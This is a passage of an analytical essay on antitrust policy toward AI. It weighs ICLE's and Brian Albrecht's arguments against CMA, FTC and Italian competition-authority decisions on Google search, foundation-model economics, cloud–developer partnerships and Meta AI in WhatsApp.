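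The CMA looked for evidence of switching and disagreed with Albrecht and the International Center for Law and Economics. In its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (October 2025), it concluded that Google's power was entrenched despite AI. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Meta AI together received between 5% and 10% as many queries, of every kind, as Google Search. In a consumer survey, between 5% and 9% of people used assistants often or most often for tasks such as finding a product or a simple fact. People who used assistants still used search engines, sometimes to check the assistants' answers. Bing's UK share was below 5%.

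Query counts are only a rough measure of how much chatbots compete with Google. One chatbot conversation can replace several searches, so the count may understate the competition, but many chatbot requests are for computer code or drafts of letters, which were never part of Google's search business. The CMA acknowledged that chatbot requests and searches aren't directly comparable. It also relied on Google's ability to respond, since Google could put AI into its own search results and controlled Android and Chrome, through which many people reach a search engine. The CMA thought AI assistants would face many of the same barriers as other search engines.

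The scope of the decision partly reflected ICLE's argument. The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features built into Google Search, but left out the separate Gemini assistant because assistants were a small, new and fast-changing business. Officials promised to consult the public before adding it. Gemini has since grown to a billion monthly users, which makes the question of whether to add it more pressing, but also shows Google absorbing part of the threat from AI assistants, as the CMA expected.

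### High fixed costs and the threat of entry

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that developers currently compete fiercely, but that the economics of foundation models favour concentration in a few firms. This is because training a model costs a great deal, answering one more question costs little, and the same model can serve many uses.

An invented example shows the advantage of size. Suppose training a model costs $100 million and each unit of use costs another $1 to supply. A firm that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while one that sells 10 million has an average cost of $11. If their models are equally good, the larger firm can profit at a price that would make the smaller one lose money.

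High fixed costs do not automatically let the surviving firm overcharge. In the early 1980s the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig showed that even a monopolist might have to charge a competitive price if its market were perfectly contestable, meaning that rivals could enter and get their investment back when they left. If the large firm in the example charged $3, a newcomer could enter at $2.90, take the customers and earn a profit. When the large firm cut its price, the newcomer would sell its equipment and leave. To keep newcomers out, the large firm would have to hold its price at $2, just enough to cover its costs.

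The raid works only if the newcomer can get its $100 million back. An airline that leaves a route can fly its planes elsewhere, but an AI developer can't return the chip-hours it has used. Renting the chips doesn't help, because the rent can't be recovered either. Once the newcomer has trained its model, the incumbent can drop its price close to $1 and still cover the cost of supplying each unit, while the newcomer loses most of its investment. If the newcomer expects this, it will stay out, and the incumbent can keep charging more than $2. The market for foundation models is therefore not contestable in the strict sense. Policy writers often use the word more loosely. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), for example, calls for a "diversified, contestable, and competitive market".

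Albrecht's case rests on dynamic competition, which can occur even when companies can't recover all their costs on leaving the market. A newcomer may accept a large unrecoverable cost if it hopes to overtake the leader with a better product. The leader's investment also loses value quickly, because last year's model attracts fewer customers and the company must pay to train another. Each new generation of models gives rivals another chance to overtake the leader, but if each also costs more than the last, as Korinek and Vipra fear, fewer companies will be able to afford to try.

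### How many developers are really competing?

The number of serious developers has grown so far. The OECD found that the number on the price-quality frontier, where no competitor offers a model at least as good for less money, rose from two to eight in three years. This is strong evidence that the market had not already closed. But a developer can reach the frontier with a cheap, middling model as well as with the best one, and the count does not measure sales. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

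The count is smaller if it includes only the developers of the most capable systems. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison with railways and other natural monopolies, but even they count only about three such developers. This is compatible with the larger count, because customers can have many good, cheap models to choose from even if few developers offer the most capable ones.

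Mert Demirer and his coauthors studied entry using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to many models through one connection. They found that the number of models and the number of companies making or hosting them grew rapidly. Their data records what people use, which is better evidence of competition than a list of product launches. However, OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change suppliers faster than most businesses.

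Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might limit prices even if few companies can afford to train the best models. Manne, Auer and colleagues quote Susan Athey, formerly the Justice Department's chief antitrust economist, who suggested that two or three sufficiently good open models could restrain the companies that charge for theirs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

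A three-month lead gives a developer little time to overcharge for a more capable model. But benchmarks measure capability, and businesses may also care about security, reliability and how well a model works with their existing software. They may also hesitate to depend on a Chinese supplier. Open models limit the leading developers' power to overcharge only as long as someone pays to train them and gives them away.

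Brian Albrecht, one of Auer's co-authors, takes a more confident view in the International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, arguing that durable market power and demonstrable harm to competition remain hard to find. He asks whether the industry has moved towards monopolistic control or proven harm, or towards "layered, dynamic competition". The evidence favours the second description, but these two options leave out the market that the OECD describes, in which a handful of companies compete hard now but might compete less later.

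### Are business customers getting stuck?

Whether newcomers challenge the leading developers may depend on how easily businesses can switch suppliers. A company that uses a model to summarise emails can replace it in an afternoon, but one that has built agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may have spent months adapting instructions, tests and connections to one model and would have to redo much of that work to switch. The venture-capital firm a16z reported from its 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs that switching was becoming harder for this reason.

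Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found something similar in a mid-2025 survey. Only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and the rest had made no change. Low switching doesn't prove that customers are stuck, since people also stay with a supplier that keeps improving. To tell the difference, an authority would need to know what customers do when a rival becomes clearly better or their own supplier raises its prices.

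Menlo's figures also show that a leader can lose market share even when most customers don't switch. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, and that Anthropic overtook it with 32%. In a market growing that fast, a challenger can win new spending without persuading many established customers to move. That gets harder as growth slows, when a newcomer that matches the leaders' technology may find far fewer uncommitted customers than Anthropic did.

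## Should competition authorities act early on AI partnerships?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the newcomers that did most to unsettle the largest technology companies, relied on those companies for money and computing power. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that a leading model cost close to $1 billion to train, and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

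AI partnerships complicate one of ICLE's main arguments. In *CMA Invitation to Comment on AI Partnerships*, Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2024) wrote that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not have grown as they did if incumbents could easily carry their dominance into AI. But an incumbent that can't outcompete a startup may still buy a stake in it, and perhaps gain some influence over its decisions.

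Authorities targeted partnerships first partly because they were easier to examine than the market as a whole. A deal has a contract, named parties and a date, and merger law lets an authority act on predicted harm. The law also presses officials to decide quickly. In the UK, the CMA normally has four months after a deal is completed, or after the facts become public, to send it for an in-depth investigation.

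### ICLE's case on the three deals

Manne and colleagues argued mainly that the large companies had not gained control of the startups. Amazon was investing $4 billion in Anthropic, about 22% of its reported valuation of $18.4 billion, and according to press reports would get no board seat or special voting rights. Microsoft was investing $16 million in Mistral, which was worth $2.1 billion, for a stake of less than 1%.

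In the Inflection deal, Microsoft hired two of the company's three founders instead of buying shares. It also paid a reported $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to sell access to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues wrote that hiring founders "currently does not fall under the scope of merger laws". They conceded that the licence, depending on its terms, might give Microsoft some limited control over Inflection, but saw no evidence that it would.

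They also thought mistaken intervention would be unusually harmful to the UK. They read remarks by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as a sign that the UK had a chance to attract investment away from the EU, but a reputation for blocking startup acquisitions could send startups elsewhere. Many founders hope to sell their company one day, and investors are more willing to back them if a sale looks possible.

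Manne and colleagues were wrong to argue that when a big technology company takes over an AI startup or hires its team, the deal carries little risk because it is not a horizontal merger, meaning one between competitors. Microsoft and Inflection both offered chatbots, and Amazon had its own family of models, Titan.

### The CMA's lower test

UK merger law can apply before one company controls another. The lowest level of influence it covers is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without being able to dictate it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a supplier might gain such influence with few or no shares. If a developer depends heavily on one company for computing power or for reaching customers, that company may be able to shape its decisions. Exclusive contracts and restrictions on how the developer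 sells its models make this more likely.

The CMA examined five deals:

| Deal | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Outside merger law: too small in the UK |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did not qualify for investigation |
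| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No new merger: influence had not become control |

The CMA reached the same conclusion as ICLE about Mistral, but checked more first. Microsoft had no board seat or veto, and Mistral's other investors held far more of the company. The CMA then looked at the commercial terms. Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and also sold its models through Amazon and Snowflake, so it didn't depend on Microsoft.

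Amazon's deal with Anthropic left the question of influence open. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) confirmed that Amazon's investment could convert only into non-voting shares, which strengthens ICLE's point about control. It also reported that Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. Manne and colleagues, working from public reports, did not discuss these rights, which Amazon had disclosed in reply to the CMA's questions.

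It never had to decide whether they did so here. UK merger law applied only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and neither was true. Current sales are a poor guide to how important a young AI company will become. By January 2026, Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $350 billion, about 19 times the figure ICLE had used.

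### Can hiring a team be a merger?

The CMA rejected ICLE's view that Microsoft's hiring fell outside merger law. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, Microsoft had taken on almost all of Inflection's staff, and their knowledge was central to the business. AI technology goes out of date quickly without people to develop it. The CMA concluded that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", might count as a merger. Microsoft had also acquired rights to Inflection's technology, so the CMA did not have to decide whether the hiring alone would have been enough.

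The deal also had to pass the 25% test. The CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business, reasoning that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI. Together they had more than a quarter of UK web visits to chatbots, and Inflection added no more than five percentage points. A company's influence over one startup can therefore help give the CMA jurisdiction over its later deal with another.

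The CMA established that it could intervene but found no reason to. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and was struggling to keep them. It stood out for its emotional intelligence, but rivals did not regard this as a threat and could have copied it. Businesses that had considered Inflection's model saw nothing that made it more attractive than the alternatives. ICLE was right that this deal would do little harm, though it was wrong about the law.

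The CMA's approach reduces legal certainty. In MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, a critic of the dependency test asked, "What's the limiting principle?" Netflix relies on Amazon's cloud, and Apple has bought essential chips from Qualcomm, yet few people would call either relationship a merger. The CMA answers that dependence matters only if it lets the supplier influence the customer's commercial policy. That would probably exclude most ordinary supply contracts, but companies can't always tell in advance whether a partnership will meet that test.

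### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI changed

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was much closer than any of the three deals ICLE had discussed. The CMA said in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft may have played an important part in his return, and the CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft's influence had become control.

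The contracts had already changed several times. At first, only Microsoft could sell the partnership's technology. In 2021 OpenAI gained the right to sell it too, but Microsoft remained its exclusive supplier of computing power. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged most of that exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity, meaning OpenAI had to offer it the business first. Microsoft also let OpenAI build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. This allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that began with $100 billion. Microsoft kept exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models.

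Two months later, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, giving particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's computing power. It added that this decision did not rule out competition concerns about the partnership. The law firm Macfarlanes suggested that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the inquiry. If they did, the CMA influenced the partnership without issuing an order. But OpenAI also needed more computing power than Microsoft was supplying, which would have been reason enough to renegotiate.

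The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", and pointed to the British government's call for regulators to help the economy grow, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The new contract gave the CMA a legal reason for its decision, whether or not officials felt pressure from the government.

### Albrecht and the FTC's inquiry

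The FTC began its own study in January 2024, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on the FTC’s AI Investigation* records Albrecht telling the news outlet GZero that the inquiry had a flavour of "we need to do something, and this is something". He thought Khan regretted how little scrutiny earlier technology takeovers had received and wanted to act sooner this time. In his view, she had been too keen to bring any technology case rather than good ones.

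Albrecht was more moderate on partnerships than in his criticism of Khan. He said that partnerships deserved no special immunity, but that agencies had often treated investments and joint ventures more leniently than takeovers and should continue to do so. He also said that fear of the FTC made investments "relatively more attractive than acquisitions".

That observation is a problem for the leniency he recommends. If companies choose partnerships because authorities are tougher on takeovers, some partnerships will be takeovers in disguise, and leniency would reward companies for disguising them. Albrecht could reply that authorities should instead be less strict about takeovers, so that companies can choose whichever arrangement suits them. Until that happens, an authority has good reason to look at what a deal does and give less weight to what the parties call it.

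The FTC's staff published their findings a year later. The cloud companies had acquired rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted and to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services. Anthropic, for example, had reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Staff called this "circular spending". The arrangement lets a startup pay for computing power with shares instead of cash it doesn't have, but keeps a very large customer away from rival cloud companies.

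The FTC staff saw three possible dangers. Developers might find it harder to switch cloud suppliers. The cloud companies, which make their own models, might learn technical and commercial secrets from their partners. They might also favour those partners over other developers when chips are scarce. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed computing power in short bursts.

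A cloud company can profit from refusing to supply its partner's rivals even if it doesn't control the partner. Suppose it earns $10 million a year in profit by renting chips to a small developer, and its partner would earn an extra $30 million if the cloud company turned that developer away. With no stake in the partner, the cloud company would lose $10 million by refusing. With a right to 22% of the partner's profits, it would get back $6.6 million, still too little to make refusal worthwhile. With 40%, it would get back $12 million and come out ahead, even without a vote in the partner's affairs. The partner would gain little, however, if the small developer could rent chips elsewhere. Manne and colleagues concentrated on votes and board seats and left out the incentive created by a share of profits.

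The FTC's staff did not show that any cloud company had acted this way. They said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* he advised readers to skip the section on future dangers or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He thought a study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. But he also wanted the FTC to make sure that big technology companies did not control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat, a concern close to Khan's.

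Auer and Zúñiga returned to the subject later in 2025 in *AI Partnerships and Competition*, a white paper for ICLE. They argue that partnerships usually help competition by giving startups money, infrastructure and customers, and that falling prices and new entrants are evidence against the authorities' fears. They oppose widening merger law to cover partnerships that give no control, because companies would no longer know which deals were safe. They acknowledge that firms often structure these deals to avoid the thresholds for merger review. This is legal, but it makes the thresholds a poor guide to which deals matter.

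### The cost of being wrong

The error-cost argument favours waiting unless the expected harm from allowing a deal is greater than the expected benefit lost by blocking it. If p is the probability that the deal is harmful, H is the total harm from allowing a bad deal, and B is the benefit lost by blocking a good one, then blocking makes sense when p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B/(B + H).

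If the two mistakes are equally serious, the authority should block any deal that is more likely than not to do harm. If competitors would soon undo the damage, so that H is only a quarter of B, it should block only when it is more than 80% sure of harm. If the damage would last and H is four times B, it should block when the chance of harm is above 20%. Judge Easterbrook argues that markets correct themselves, which in these terms means that H is usually small.

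Albrecht argues that officials predict worst when technology is changing fast, which is a good reason to distrust their estimate of p. But the claim that the market will correct itself is also a prediction, about H, and fast change makes it unreliable too. A new technology may displace today's leaders, or it may give them a last chance to buy the companies that would have replaced them. Khan drew the opposite lesson from Albrecht's when the FTC released its staff's findings, saying that enforcers "must stay vigilant".

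Waiting is most attractive when an authority can learn more and still act later, but often it can't. The US government sued Google over search in 2020 and won its case only in 2024. The European Commission ruled against Google over Android in 2018, and the EU's General Court did not uphold most of that decision until 2022. During such cases, customers form habits and developers adapt their software to one supplier's chips. If a cloud company has learned how its partner trains models, a court can't take that knowledge away.

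Merger review is much quicker. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) took seven weeks from its formal launch. But an authority that passes up a review may not get another chance, as the CMA found with OpenAI. In 2019 its officials saw no reason to examine Microsoft's first investment, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told them about its new agreement with OpenAI in early 2023, they decided that Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that this had not changed. By then it was too late to review the original deal.

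Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the best example for those who favour acting early, but it also shows why acting early is hard. If the CMA had blocked Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019, it might have preserved a more independent OpenAI or prevented ChatGPT, and no official could have known which.

An authority can also investigate without blocking anything. Manne and colleagues argued that the public evidence did not justify even this, and warned that the threat of intervention could discourage useful deals. The CMA's inquiry did not obviously discourage Amazon, which announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic in November 2024, two months after the inquiry closed. But the CMA had just allowed Amazon's first $4 billion investment, so this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a stricter authority. The inquiry did uncover rights that were missing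 from public reports, at a much lower risk to competition than a mistaken ban.

### Assistants inside existing services

By 2026 the dispute covered not only large companies' investments in AI startups but also the AI they built into their own products. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, asked for views on chatbots and similar assistants. In its reply, ICLE argued that regulators now object to both of an incumbent's options, partnering with an AI developer or building its own assistant. It urged the authority not to presume that building an assistant into an existing service is harmful, and to ask whether rivals have other ways to reach customers.

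Its main example is WhatsApp. In July 2025 the Italian competition authority began investigating Meta for placing its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp's search bar, where users could not remove it. The legal theory is tying, in which a dominant company uses one product to push another. The authority must show that the two products are distinct, that Meta dominates messaging, that users can't get WhatsApp without the assistant, and that the arrangement could exclude rivals.

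ICLE doubts the last point, because Meta AI's market share was about 0.2% in the year to March 2025 and still below 1% in January 2026. If these figures count visits to websites, as ICLE's figures for ChatGPT do, they would miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, the use that worries the Italians. ICLE also notes that ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from about 86% to 65% as Google's Gemini grew, and takes this as a sign that leadership can change quickly. But Google builds Gemini into its own services, so Gemini's growth may also show how much an incumbent gains from doing so.

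Meta's next step, in October 2025, was harder to defend as a product improvement. It changed its terms so that companies whose main product was an AI assistant could no longer offer it through WhatsApp's business service. Meta said the service was meant for businesses talking to their customers and that supporting chatbots would be costly. ChatGPT and Copilot had other ways to reach people, but ICLE acknowledges that smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia had no distribution channels of their own. In December the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated.

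An order like this is a compromise between waiting and imposing a permanent ban. It keeps rivals in the market while officials gather evidence, and they can lift it if they turn out to be wrong. It also supports ICLE's view that existing competition law can deal with AI, since Italian officials acted within months and without new legislation.

ICLE told the French authority that it faced "two symmetrical risks", acting too late and acting too early. Albrecht and his co-authors took a less even-handed position in Canada in January 2026, when they followed Easterbrook in treating wrongful bans as the more lasting mistake. If the risks are symmetrical, an authority has no general reason to wait and has to judge from the evidence in each case which mistake would be harder to undo.
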